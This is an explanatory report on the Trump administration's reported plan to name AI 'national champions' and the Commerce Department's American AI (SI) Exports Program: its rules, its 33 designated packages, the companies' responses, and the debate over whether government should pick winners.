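# Reactions to the Trump administration's plan to name AI "national champions"

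## What was reported and what was announced

Under its AI "national champions" plan, the Trump administration is trying to help American AI companies sell abroad, especially where they compete with Chinese suppliers. A national champion is a company that a government favours so that it can win markets for the country. The Wall Street Journal reported on 15 November 2026 that the administration was about to give that title to more than two dozen US firms. On 16 November the Commerce Department picked 33 AI export packages, led by 19 companies, for US officials to promote to foreign buyers. Its announcement did not contain the term "national champion".

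In October 2025, the Commerce Department had launched the program behind that announcement. Some of the praise and criticism therefore predates the Journal's story and is only about the program.

### The Journal's report

The Journal's reporters, Yoko Kubota and Amrith Ramkumar, relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. Their story named five companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*, an article for the technology site The Next Web. Nvidia designs the chips that most leading AI models run on. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power and sell AI services that run on it. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would unveil the full list, perhaps within a week, though the date could still change.

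The administration wants foreign governments and companies to choose American AI over Chinese AI, and the Journal described bundling as its main tool. Under the plan, a hospital network or a ministry could buy chips, models and software together instead of finding separate sellers and making the products work together. China is also promoting its own AI abroad. Stan noted that Chinese state media reported in October 2026 that Beijing had cleared two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, to take their models overseas. InternetUA's *Адміністрація Трампа надасть NVIDIA статус «національного чемпіона» у сфері ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Journal's story, gives Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and network equipment, as an example of the competition.

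The chosen firms could expect faster decisions on export licences, official help in foreign markets and access to federal financing. (An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled product, such as an advanced AI chip, to a given foreign customer.)

Reuters ran a short item on the story but said it could not immediately verify it. The Jerusalem Post carried the item under the headline *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*, which misstated the reported number, "more than two dozen". Until the Commerce Department commented, reports of the plan relied on one newspaper's anonymous sources. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid a personal scandal that raised national-security questions, so several of the first summaries gave as much space to Nvidia's troubles as to the plan.

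### The program Commerce was already running

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on 23 July 2025. "Stack" is the industry's word for the layers of technology that together make a working system. The order told Commerce to seek out export offers that cover all of them, and the program's name for such an offer is a full-stack package. It has to include:

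- hardware, meaning chips and servers built for AI, and data-centre storage;
- data, meaning the systems that collect, move and label the material a model works with;
- the AI models themselves;
- cybersecurity;
- applications for particular sectors.

The package from Salesforce, a business-software company, is one example. According to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, it runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture, on infrastructure in the United States. Informatica handles data governance. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, run on models from Salesforce and other companies, and the customer works with them through a Salesforce platform called Agentforce.

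Few companies make every layer themselves, so most need partners. The company or group of companies that offers a package is called a consortium. The firm that organises it is the lead company, which Commerce calls the "anchor member". A firm can lead several consortia, or supply a layer to another firm's consortium without leading any.

The American AI Exports Program has two kinds of consortia, which its website calls pre-set and on-demand. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers a complete stack to any suitable buyer. Together, the pre-set packages make up the "menu" that US officials show to foreign customers. An on-demand consortium forms for a specific deal and has to supply only the layers that deal requires. All 33 packages that Commerce designated on 16 November are pre-set.

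Commerce designates a package by adding it to the menu. The Commerce Secretary makes that decision after consulting the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase*, a report on the call for proposals. Designation only makes a package eligible for help. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) cites a Commerce notice of 10 April 2026 under which officials may assist a consortium when they judge that doing so serves US interests. The notice rules out any guarantee of financing or other benefits.

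The program took sixteen months to get from the order to its first designations:

- **23 July 2025.** Trump signed the order and gave Commerce 90 days to establish the program.
- **21 October 2025.** Commerce announced the launch, on the ninetieth day. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's note to clients, gives the stated goal as American leadership in AI and less international dependence on the AI of foreign adversaries.
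- **17 November 2025.** Commerce extended the period in which it was collecting information from industry. Companies had asked for more time, to judge by the title of the release in International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*, the list kept by Commerce's export-promotion arm.
- **March 2026.** Commerce announced that it would take proposals from 1 April. Axios described the rollout up to then as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion".
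- **1 April to 30 June 2026.** Consortia applied. The formal invitation, International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, covered only the standing teams. William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, said in a release from the International Trade Administration that he wanted the world's next AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values".
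- **6 July 2026.** Commerce reported 78 applications, in International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026), and promised to review each against criteria it had already published.
- **29 September 2026.** Trump signed another order, which made "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the administration's official replacement for "AI".

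That last order is why the American AI Exports Program is now called the American SI Exports Program. The new name does not imply that the products are more capable than before. Commerce made the change quickly but not very thoroughly. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), a page about a planned gateway for companies that want to export, used "SI" throughout its text by 2 October, but the description attached to the picture still read "National AI Center Building". Stan's November article also applies the new term retroactively, giving the subject of the 2025 order as the "SI technology stack", a phrase that did not exist when Trump signed it.

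### Commerce's announcement

On Monday 16 November, a day after the Journal's story, Commerce designated 33 packages. The Indian news agency IANS counted 19 different lead companies on the published list, since several lead more than one consortium. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) names Microsoft and IBM among them, along with the cybersecurity firm Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. The agency also noted that Commerce awarded no contracts, but offered the 33 groups coordinated federal support in finding customers.

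American commercial diplomats will do much of the selling by presenting the packages to foreign governments and other buyers. The consortia will get priority in official meetings, faster reviews of their export licence applications and referrals to federal lenders. Stan quotes a statement in which Lutnick called the United States "the global leader in trusted SI research, development, and innovation".

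Commerce received 78 applications and made 33 designations, which leaves 45 applications unaccounted for. Stan calls the 33 the "first group", so more may follow, and a company's absence from the list is weak evidence that Commerce turned it down. The company may never have applied, or it may be supplying a layer to a consortium under another firm's name. Commerce also set 30 November as the opening date for on-demand applications, which gives firms that cannot offer a full stack a second way to take part.

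### One list or two

Most of the evidence suggests that Commerce's list is the one the Journal had heard about, though some of it doesn't fit.

The benefits are the best evidence that the plan the Journal reported is the American AI Exports Program. The Journal reported that national champions would get priority export licensing, government advocacy and access to federal financing. A Chinese summary of its story, 金融界's *特朗普政府拟推出AI"国家冠军"计划！英伟达、微软、亚马逊等20多家巨头入选* (2026), attributes these benefits to the website that Commerce set up for the plan. The exports program has such a website, and its home page, American AI Exports Program's *Accelerating American AI across the world*, promises consortia the same benefits. 金融界 adds that the government first announced the plan about a year earlier without publishing any companies' names. This fits the program's launch in October 2025, and no one has shown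 that it fits any other announcement.

InternetUA likewise credits the benefits to Commerce and traces the plan to the July 2025 order, and EconoTimes presented the Journal's story alongside the program's rules on the morning of 16 November. 金融界 published at about 5:20 that morning, Washington time, and EconoTimes about two hours later. Commerce had not yet announced anything, so neither was interpreting the story in light of the announcement. They do not confirm the story independently, since everything they say about the "champions" comes from the Journal. But they are decent evidence of what the Journal was describing, which looks like the exports program.

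Other details in the Journal's report also match the program. The Journal expected Lutnick to make the announcement, and the program's rules give him the final decision on designation. It expected bundles of chips, models and other products, which is what a full-stack package is. It also expected news within a week, and the news came within a day. A separate champions scheme would have the same department giving out the same benefits for the same purpose in the same week, and it is hard to see what that would add.

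Several mismatches count against this, starting with the phrase "national champions" itself. If it was the administration's own label, Commerce could have used it on 16 November but did not. There are two possible explanations, though both are guesses. The administration may have avoided the phrase because it had already started a National Champions Initiative in February 2026, meant for partner countries' companies rather than American ones. Or the phrase may have been shorthand among officials that nobody intended for a press release.

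The numbers also differ. The Journal reported more than two dozen companies, but Commerce's list has only 19 lead companies. It also has 33 packages, but those are not companies, and a reporter who had heard "33" would more likely have written "more than 30". Anthropic, one of the five firms in the Journal's story, leads none of the packages.

The Journal's sources may have counted every firm with a significant part in a consortium, not only the lead companies. That would explain both problems, because the total could then easily pass two dozen and Anthropic could be on the list as a supplier of models for another company's package. Salesforce's offer, which leaves room for other companies' models, shows that such arrangements exist, but not that Anthropic is in one. Alternatively, the sources may have had an earlier or looser version of the list, and some names may have changed before Commerce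 published it.

The last piece of contrary evidence is Stan's article of 19 November. Three days after the designations, she wrote that the program was going ahead while Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were "reportedly set to be named" national champions, as if that were still to come. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Stan had treated the two as separate from the start. Her article of 16 November describes the Journal's plan and then mentions the exports program as something Commerce "already runs". The later article links back to the earlier one and cites no new source for a second list. It does show that, as far as a reporter following the story knew, no official had publicly tied the phrase "national champions" to the 33 packages by 19 November.

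So the program is almost certainly the one the Journal reported on, and the list is probably the same, though some names may differ. A Commerce statement using the phrase "national champions", or a second set of names, would settle the question.

Whether the two lists are the same matters mainly for interpreting people's reactions. A critic writing early on 16 November had only five company names and a short account of the benefits, and could not have known who led what. Salesforce, which confirmed its place on 19 November, was responding to a designation that Commerce had actually made. If the lists are the same, the critic and Salesforce were discussing the same thing. If a separate title is still to come, Salesforce was not responding to the Journal's story, and neither were the other companies that have thanked Commerce for a designation.

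## How packages were chosen and how the chosen companies responded

Commerce judged export packages, not companies, under rules that the International Trade Administration published in April 2026. A package had to meet certain conditions, and then the Commerce Secretary had to decide that it served the national interest. The number of places was not fixed, so the list of 33 is a poor guide to which companies the administration favours most.

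### Who could apply

Any group of companies could apply if it was able to supply all five layers of the AI stack in at least one foreign market. The group needed no particular legal form, and Commerce set no minimum or maximum number of members. One company could supply several layers.

The lead company had to meet stricter conditions. It had to be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent. The US subsidiary of a Korean or British firm could therefore join a consortium but not lead one. The lead company also had to affirm that it had experience selling abroad and could manage delivery in several countries. It filed the proposal and dealt with Commerce for the consortium.

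For each layer, the firm that provides the largest share by value must be a member. Suppose a package contains $60 million of servers from one firm and $40 million of networking equipment from another. The server maker must join, but the networking firm can stay outside as an ordinary supplier. A list of members therefore shows the largest supplier in each layer, but may leave out many companies whose products are in the package. Commerce asked applicants to describe the two largest outside providers for hardware, data and applications, but not for models or cybersecurity.

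### Rules on ownership and origin

The firmest rules are about "countries of concern", a category that Congress defined in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act and that includes China. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in such a country or be majority-owned from one. The other rules depend on the layer:

| Layer | Main rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | US content makes up at least 51 percent of the value | Commerce may accept less |
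| Data, cybersecurity and applications | Members may be foreign, but not from a country of concern | None |
| AI models | Americans own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model | Some open-weight models, and some foreign developers selling in their home country |

The hardware rule could be hard to meet because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including many that American companies design. Commerce counts the value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. For a chip designed in the United States but made in Taiwan, the share of value that counts as American may depend on whether Commerce treats the design work as a service "associated with the manufacturing".

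An applicant that makes "reasonable efforts" and shows 51 percent gets a presumption in its favour, but no right to designation. Commerce may still designate an applicant that falls short, or ask it for changes.

The rules on Chinese hardware are less clear. The notice bars companies from countries of concern as members or subcontractors, but it requires applicants to disclose any hardware that such companies provide. The most likely reading is that a package may contain some Chinese components, bought through the ordinary supply chain, as long as the applicant declares them.

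Commerce made an exception to its ownership rule for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer need not be American-owned if a company that meets the rule deploys, secures and supports the model. An American firm could therefore build a package around a European open-weight model. But Commerce refuses any package with an open-weight model from a developer in a country of concern, whoever runs it, which rules out DeepSeek's models.

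The last exception is for foreign companies that the notice calls "National Champion Enterprises". In exceptional cases, Commerce may designate a package in which a foreign company supplies the models or the largest share of the hardware. The Secretary has to find that the company's participation serves the US national interest, and the exception applies only in the company's home country. A French model developer, for example, could qualify in a package for France but not in one for Morocco. The rule could matter for packages with large foreign partners, such as Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN.

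The notice, like the National Champions Initiative of February 2026, uses the phrase for partner countries' companies rather than American ones. Commerce is therefore more likely to have left the phrase out of its November announcement on purpose.

### From proposal to decision

A proposal had to list the members, the layers each would supply and the companies that would build, own and run the system. It also had to cover:

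- at least one target country or region, and the foreign competitors there;
- privacy and security measures, and the cybersecurity standards they would meet;
- the kinds of federal help the applicants wanted, which could include loans, equity investment and political risk insurance;
- products, destinations or users that might raise export-control problems;
- a statement of how the package would advance the aims of the 2025 order.

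Commerce could designate a package that no foreign buyer had asked for. Applicants could attach letters from interested buyers, but these were optional. Commerce's notice said a proposal would generally be stronger if demand already existed and US officials could influence a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern.

Commerce first checked that a proposal was complete, which it expected to take 14 business days. It then reviewed the substance with the State, Defense and Energy departments, which the Commerce Secretary has to consult, and with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

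Commerce intended to decide within 60 days of finding a proposal complete. On that timetable, a consortium that applied on the last day, 30 June, could have expected an answer by about 19 September. The announcement came roughly eight weeks later. The timetable was a goal, and requests for more information could extend it.

The notice lists four things for officials to consider:

1. whether the proposal complies with the program's requirements;
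2. how far it could advance the order's policy goals;
3. its national-security risks, including who would use the technology and for what;
4. its cybersecurity, judged against American standards or comparable ones.

None of these is a test of price or of how well the products work. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, a page on the program's website, promises foreign buyers a menu of "vetted" packages. A hospital that picks one can reasonably assume that US officials have looked into the package's ownership and security, but it would still have to find out for itself whether the software reads scans well or whether another supplier would charge half as much.

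The Secretary has wide discretion. Commerce uses no fixed scoring formula and can weigh the four considerations differently for each proposal and market. The notice promises that "any proposal determined to be in the national interest will be designated", but the Secretary makes that determination, and another clause says the government has no obligation to designate anything. In practice, the promise means that Commerce will not reject a good proposal because it has already accepted too many.

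A reasonable argument for this flexibility is that a chatbot for a tax office and a computing cluster for a foreign army carry very different risks, and a single formula would probably handle one of them badly. The drawback is that outsiders cannot use the criteria to work out why one application succeeded and another did not. Rejected applicants get a notice and may submit a revised proposal, but Commerce did not promise them reasons or an appeal.

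### How to read the list

AMD, which designs AI chips and competes with Nvidia, leads 11 of the 33 packages and is a partner in four more. Nvidia leads only one and is named in ten others. The 22 packages that AMD doesn't lead are led by 18 companies, including Nvidia, at least 14 of which lead just one each.

How far AMD is ahead of Nvidia depends on what one counts. AMD leads 11 packages and Nvidia leads only one, but the gap is smaller when counting every package in which each company has a part, with 15 for AMD and 11 for Nvidia. The package Nvidia leads includes more than 50 firms, so a count of partners could make Nvidia look like the centre of the whole program.

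The number of packages a company leads depends heavily on how it applied. A proposal could cover one country, a region or the whole world, and a company could file as many as it liked. If Commerce approved every proposal, a firm that filed ten, each with different partners or for a different region, would lead ten times as many packages as a firm with identical products that filed a single worldwide proposal.

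AMD's total shows that it organised at least eleven proposals that Commerce found acceptable, which took considerable work. It may also help AMD commercially, since a foreign buyer looking through the menu will see its name repeatedly. But Commerce did not rank the proposals, so AMD's eleven places do not mean that officials preferred its chips.

Anthropic leads no package and is a partner in two. This is not good evidence that the government snubbed it over their earlier disputes, since the list would look the same if Anthropic had never applied to lead a package. Anthropic's models could also be in other packages without its name appearing, because only the largest provider of models in a package has to be a member.

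Anthropic's two partnerships fit the idea that the Journal's sources counted important partners as well as lead companies. The sources cannot have counted every member, because their total was "more than two dozen" and Nvidia's package alone has more than 50 members.

### OpenAI's one-member package

OpenAI, a company known mainly for its models, is the only member of one package's consortium. The rules set no minimum number of members and allow one member to supply every layer.

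Hardware is the difficult part, because OpenAI would have to be the largest provider by value in that layer too, and other companies make most of the chips and servers that its models run on. Commerce's definition probably resolves this, since it counts cloud services as part of the hardware layer. Commerce also said it would interpret the layers "expansively".

Suppose a foreign ministry buys an AI service from OpenAI for a single price that includes the computing power, and OpenAI pays a cloud company to run the service. To the ministry, OpenAI has provided everything. If Commerce agrees, the cloud company is a subcontractor and does not have to join. This is an inference from the rules, but it is hard to see how else a company like OpenAI could qualify alone.

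A package with one member can still depend on many suppliers. OpenAI would still have had to describe its largest outside hardware providers to Commerce and show how much of the hardware was American. The difference in size between OpenAI's package and Nvidia's, which has more than 50 firms, may reflect how the two companies organised their proposals more than how much each can do by itself.

A customer that chooses OpenAI may be able to sign one contract and hold one company responsible if something goes wrong. A large consortium may offer more choice, but someone has to make its products work together. Commerce left these arrangements to the applicants and asked only for a general account of who would do what.

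### What the companies said

Companies had to pay for their own proposals, with no guarantee of a return. Nineteen companies led successful proposals, which is better evidence that they welcomed the program than any press release. It shows that they thought official support was worth the trouble, but not that they agreed with the administration's wider policy on AI exports.

The first statements were mostly marketing. Armada (2026), an infrastructure company in San Francisco, issued a press release on the evening of 16 November headlined "Armada Named a Priority Team Leader in the American SI Exports Program". The April notice instead uses the term "anchor member", and it gives no anchor member priority over another. Wherever the new title came from, it makes the designation sound more exclusive than it is.

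In the same release, Armada called itself "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company", when "SI" had been the official term for less than seven weeks. "Sovereign" is a useful word for selling to foreign governments, many of which want control over the systems they depend on.

Salesforce confirmed its place three days later. According to Stan, the company said its technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries and in all 15 US Cabinet departments. It put Kendall Collins, who runs its government cloud business, in charge of the bid. That suggests Salesforce sees foreign governments as important customers for the package.

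Salesforce's figures are relevant because a lead company must have experience abroad. But they cover business that Salesforce won before its designation, so they cannot show whether the program will bring in more. Showing that would require an example of a sale that US officials helped win.

AMD led more packages than any other company but does not appear to have made a similar announcement. It had asked for Commerce's support at least eleven times, so the lack of an announcement is not a sign of reluctance.

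Neither Armada's headline nor Stan's account of Salesforce's statement applies the term "national champion" to the company. Commerce had designated both companies' packages under the exports program but had not given either company the title, which is a simpler explanation than embarrassment about the label.

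## What companies gain and whether government should pick winners

Designation guarantees a company little beyond a place on Commerce's public list. Any other benefit depends on later decisions, several of which other agencies will make. The program therefore does less to "pick winners" than the phrase "national champion" suggests, though it could still be a bad idea.

### What designation offers

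The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration set out the formal terms in its call for proposals. A designated package gets "one or more" of four kinds of help, and only when officials decide that the help serves US interests. Under a literal reading, Commerce could meet these terms by offering a consortium only a slot at a trade event.

| Benefit | What it could involve | What Commerce does not guarantee |
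|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Introductions to foreign officials, and support in a particular deal | Any specific form of support, or that the buyer will choose the package |
| Promotion | A chance to present at the program's events | Any sales |
| Export finance | Priority in passing requests to federal lenders | A loan, a guarantee or insurance |
| Licence review | Priority for licence applications linked to a particular deal | Approval |

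Designation does not give a consortium exclusive government support. Commerce kept the right to support other designated consortia, or US companies outside the program, when that serves the national interest. If an AMD consortium and an Nvidia consortium both wanted to sell to the same ministry, officials could help one, both, or a third company that had never applied.

Commerce's descriptions of the finance benefit don't quite match. On the American AI Exports Program website, Commerce says designated consortia "receive priority access to federal financing", but under the notice they only get priority in being referred to a lender. The weaker version is more likely to be right, because the notice is the formal document and Commerce's *FAQs* repeat its wording, including the condition that each lender applies its own underwriting standards to decide whether a borrower is likely to repay.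 Elsewhere on the site, Commerce says its staff will "help route and expedite" requests, which also describes a referral.

Commerce doesn't make these loans itself, so it has to refer companies elsewhere. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supports the program in its paper *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which names three agencies that could help. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods, guarantees loans from commercial banks and insures exporters against customers who don't pay. The International Development Finance Corporation invests in projects abroad, mostly in poorer countries, and insures them against political risks. The Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies and other early work.

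None of this is a cash subsidy to the lead company. *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, attributes this partly to the federal budget, which leaves the administration little room to spend or cut taxes, so it has mostly supported companies by promoting their exports.

### An illustration: from the list to a sale

The companies, country and figures in this example are invented. Suppose Commerce designates a package for reading hospital scans, including the servers, software and staff to run them.

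1. **Introduction.** A commercial officer at a US embassy shows the list to the health ministry of a middle-income country. The ministry has been talking to a Chinese supplier, and agrees to look at the American package too.
2. **Advocacy.** The ministry invites bids. The consortium asks for official support, and Commerce agrees that a sale would serve US interests. The ambassador raises the bid with the minister. If a second designated consortium is also bidding, the ambassador may have to speak for American suppliers in general.
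3. **Contract.** The consortium wins with a price of $200 million. The ministry made that choice, and Commerce is not a party to the contract.
4. **Licence.** The servers contain controlled chips, so the consortium applies for an export licence. Its application gets priority, but officials can still refuse it.
5. **Finance.** The ministry can pay $30 million at once and has to borrow $170 million. Commerce passes the request to the Export-Import Bank, which examines the ministry's finances and agrees to guarantee a commercial loan. The guarantee brings the interest rate down from 9 percent to 6 percent, which saves the ministry $5.1 million in the first year.

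The consortium can then deliver and collect its money. If the ministry later stops paying, the Export-Import Bank must cover the loss, so American taxpayers carry a risk that the consortium and the commercial bank would otherwise have shared or refused.

The cheaper loan goes to the buyer. The consortium benefits only if the loan, or the ambassador's help, wins it a sale it would otherwise have lost. If the ministry would have bought the same package at 9 percent, the US government has taken on a $170 million risk without increasing American exports.

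### The case against picking winners

Few people have made this argument about the plan itself, and as of early December 2026 no prominent economist or member of Congress appears to have used it against the Journal's report or the November list. The best-known critics wrote earlier, about stronger measures, particularly the government's purchases of shares in companies.

In June, Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, came closest to criticizing the government for picking winners. He said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that "it definitely has a flavor of picking winners and losers". The article was about export controls the administration had just placed on Anthropic's model Fable 5, and "it" could mean either those controls or the exports program. Lekas added that he hoped officials would promote American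 companies "consistently across the board", so he was not opposing promotion itself.

The oldest objection is that officials can't tell which products will succeed. The economist Anne Krueger (2025) wrote that, with Intel struggling, the administration seemed "intent on picking losers". She was writing about Intel and steel, where the government had committed itself to particular producers. It has done much less of that in the AI plan. Commerce didn't compare the packages on price or performance, and foreign buyers will decide which ones sell. If officials promote a package that nobody wants, they lose the time they spent in meetings, a much smaller loss than the government could face from owning a failing chipmaker.

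Critics who studied the program closely complained that officials had decided too little. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (May 2026) pointed out that Commerce had explained its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words and named no priority countries, leaving companies to work out which markets mattered to the United States. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, offers a possible explanation. On one of its two readings, the administration does not yet have a coherent vision for the program because officials in Commerce, State and the White House disagree about how to work with foreign partners.

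Although free-market critics want officials to make fewer choices and Just Security wanted them to make more, the two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Diplomats may not know which scan-reading software is best, but they probably know which governments are close to signing with Huawei. Just Security asked Commerce to use this knowledge about governments and let the foreign partner choose the supplier.

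When officials can hand out favours, companies have a reason to spend money lobbying for them instead of improving their products. Economists call this rent-seeking, a term Krueger introduced in 1974. One symptom, described in a Taipei Times (2026) commentary on government shareholdings, is that some institutional investors now judge companies partly by their "political relationship with the state". Speaking to Politico about the Intel purchase, the economist Mariana Mazzucato called Trump's approach "crony capitalism" and said he was "handing out favors to some" (quoted in Futurism, *Trump Card*).

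Matthew Rose, head of corporate and government affairs at Snowflake, supports the program but conceded in Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (2026) that well-connected firms had too often captured American export promotion. He thought the program had solved this because "no single company can qualify alone". But OpenAI is the only member of its consortium on Commerce's list. Even if every firm did need partners, a well-connected one could easily find them, and a consortium of such firms would be better placed to capture the program than any one of them. Rose also had an interest in the outcome, as Snowflake now leads a package.

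The rules give companies two reasons to lobby. The first is to get onto the list, which depends on the Commerce Secretary's view of the national interest. The second is to get officials to act on the listing, because it brings little benefit until they do. An ambassador with 33 packages and one meeting, for example, has to leave most of them out. Nobody has produced evidence that lobbying affected the November designations, but outsiders would find such influence hard to detect.

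Just Security warned that the program could end up "mostly claiming credit for deals U.S. firms were going to close anyway". Of the objections, this one fits the program best. Just Security cited the first project the government marketed as part of the program, an AI data centre in South Korea. South Korea is a close ally with an advanced technology industry, and American suppliers were already established there.

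Additionality is the usual term for whether government help changes what happens. Suppose officials support ten export deals worth $100 million each, and eight would have gone ahead anyway. The Commerce Department could truthfully report supporting $1 billion of exports, although its help added only $200 million.

Commerce already reports its results this way. In October 2026, the department credited its Advocacy Center with $383 billion of deals since January 2025, more than five times the $73.4 billion for the same period of the Biden administration (*Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals*, U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). The figure covers American exports in general and predates the first designations. It could have risen because advocacy improved or because companies asked for help with more of the deals they expected to win, and a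 count of successful deals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Just Security suggested that Commerce ask each company what is blocking its deal and then check whether the program's tools would remove the obstacle. This test is sensible, but Just Security acknowledged that the deals that most need help are also the most likely to be "white elephants", expensive projects with no lasting business behind them. Strictly limiting support to deals that need it would therefore push federal lenders towards riskier customers.

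Governments often find it hard to stop supporting a company, since stopping means admitting a mistake and sometimes losing jobs. Support can also weaken a company's incentives. The federal government promised MP Materials, a rare-earths miner, a customer for at least ten years, and American Action Forum's *The Push Toward State Directed Capitalism Undermines Market Competition* argues that this removed the company's incentive to be efficient. The *Taipei Times* commentary adds that state backing does damage even when the company survives, because it ties up money and workers that more productive firms could have used.

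Designation creates much weaker ties. Commerce doesn't promise to buy anything, and keeping an unsuccessful package on the list costs almost nothing. The objection becomes serious once a federal agency has lent money or taken shares, and applicants could request both. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the government held stakes in 40 companies by 19 November, and sees no exit strategy for them.

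### Free-market and progressive critics

Free-market critics object to government favouring particular companies at all. Scott Lincicome (2026) calls the growing links between the federal government and private firms "state corporatism" in *American Free Enterprise Is Under Attack*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a month before the Journal's story. Cato's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* asks Congress to stop agencies from using regulation, procurement or export controls to pick winners. It mainly opposes federal ownership of AI companies, but its reasoning would also apply to faster licences for a chosen group.

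Progressive critics are more concerned with who profits. Brian J. Chen's *The Big AI State* (2026), a January policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, lists opening foreign markets as one of the ways the government is organising the AI industry. The brief, published ten months before the designations, is the closest a progressive group came to criticising the program's purpose. In April, *The Great AI Grift* (Glickman, Kak and Myers West, 2026) called the wider AI boom a "government-backed heist". The article opens with Trump announcing his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the day he also signed the exports order. Kak and Myers West run the AI Now Institute, whose *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* opposes public rescues of the industry and cites the exports order.

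Many on the left accept that governments should shape industries. In *The Dilemma of Picking Winners*, Jeff Gordon, a law professor writing for a left-leaning legal network, thinks it is time to stop asking whether the United States should have an industrial policy, since it plainly has one. Mazzucato complained about Intel partly because Trump had chosen "without a particular strategy", which implies that a better strategy might have satisfied her.

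The important issue for these critics would be what the public gets in return. Commerce attached conditions, chiefly on American content, ownership and security, but it doesn't require proposals to include a promise to create American jobs or a share of the profits for the public. Omitting these requirements seems reasonable when the government is introducing a company to a foreign minister, but is harder to defend for a large loan guarantee, where taxpayers could lose money and have no claim on the gains.

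### The case for official help

Supporters point out that Chinese companies already have government backing. Rose wrote that China had spent a decade exporting networks and data centres to roughly 80 countries and offering state-backed financing. Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary, said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025), published in the month of Trump's order, argued that Washington had put few resources into promotion and had concentrated on a handful of rich autocracies such as the United Arab Emirates.

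Just Security criticised the program but called its strategic logic "sound". A supplier with a better product can lose the sale to a competitor that offers a cheaper loan. In the invented hospital sale, a ministry that can't borrow at 9 percent may choose the Chinese supplier even if it prefers the American software. But this argument supports help only where a subsidised Chinese bid is a real possibility, so it doesn't justify financing a data centre in a country that would have bought American chips anyway.

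Some buyers also want to deal with a government. A ministry about to run its hospitals on foreign technology may worry that Washington will change the rules later, and no company can reassure it about that. Just Security suggested that foreign banks, telecoms companies and utilities might want assurances on security or regulation that no commercial contract could provide. But official backing puts off some buyers, who don't want to look dependent on the United States.

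The other main argument concerns the cost of entering a new market. A company has to find out who makes the decisions, what the law requires and which local partners are reliable. If this costs $300,000 whatever the size of the sale, it adds 30 percent to the cost of a $1 million contract but only 0.3 percent to that of a $100 million contract. Small exporters may therefore stay out of a market even when customers there would like their products. An embassy that already knows the relevant ministry can provide the same information to many companies for much less.

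This is a good argument for export promotion but a rather poor one for the program's first round, because Microsoft and IBM don't need an embassy to find them customers. A small company with one excellent product could take part only by finding partners for the other layers, and Just Security thought this put such firms at a disadvantage. *America's AI Exports Program*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, recommends dropping the consortium requirement for American companies that have no foreign partners. The on-demand track, which doesn't require a full stack, could also help small companies.

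### Thirty-three packages instead of one champion

Traditional champion policies usually backed a single company, so the policy failed if that company did. In 1966, for example, France created the computer maker CII to compete with IBM.

Commerce's list, by contrast, contains direct competitors, including AMD and Nvidia, and Commerce can add any later proposal that it finds to be in the national interest. A buyer who dislikes one package can choose another. This weakens most of the classic objections, because officials haven't had to bet on one technology and no company can rely on being the only American bidder.

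The reply is less convincing on lobbying. Even with a long list, the government will later have to choose which companies to help, and those decisions will be less visible than the list. Commerce could reduce the problem by telling foreign buyers about every designated package that suits their needs and letting them compare.

### Evidence from China and the Export-Import Bank

Economists have tested some of these arguments, though not on AI exports. *Industrial Policy and Competition*, by Philippe Aghion, Jing Cai, Mathias Dewatripont and colleagues (2015), examined subsidies, tax holidays, cheap loans and tariffs for medium-sized and large Chinese industrial firms from 1998 to 2007. It tracked each firm's productivity, meaning how much it produced from given amounts of labour, equipment and materials.

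Support was more likely to accompany higher productivity growth in sectors where firms already competed hard. It also worked better when governments spread it across many firms in a sector instead of concentrating it on a few. The paper's explanation is that firms prefer to avoid competition by making different products, but support for a whole sector can draw several of them into the same market, where each has to innovate to stay ahead.

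That finding favours a list of 33 over a single champion, but it applies only loosely to the exports program. The study covered manufacturing inside China, while Commerce wants more sales abroad, and a company can export more without becoming more productive. The researchers also couldn't assign subsidies at random, so officials may have favoured sectors that were going to do well anyway. Finally, the results in China depended on how widely governments spread the help, so the length of Commerce's list would make little difference if one company got most of the loans and ambassadors' time.

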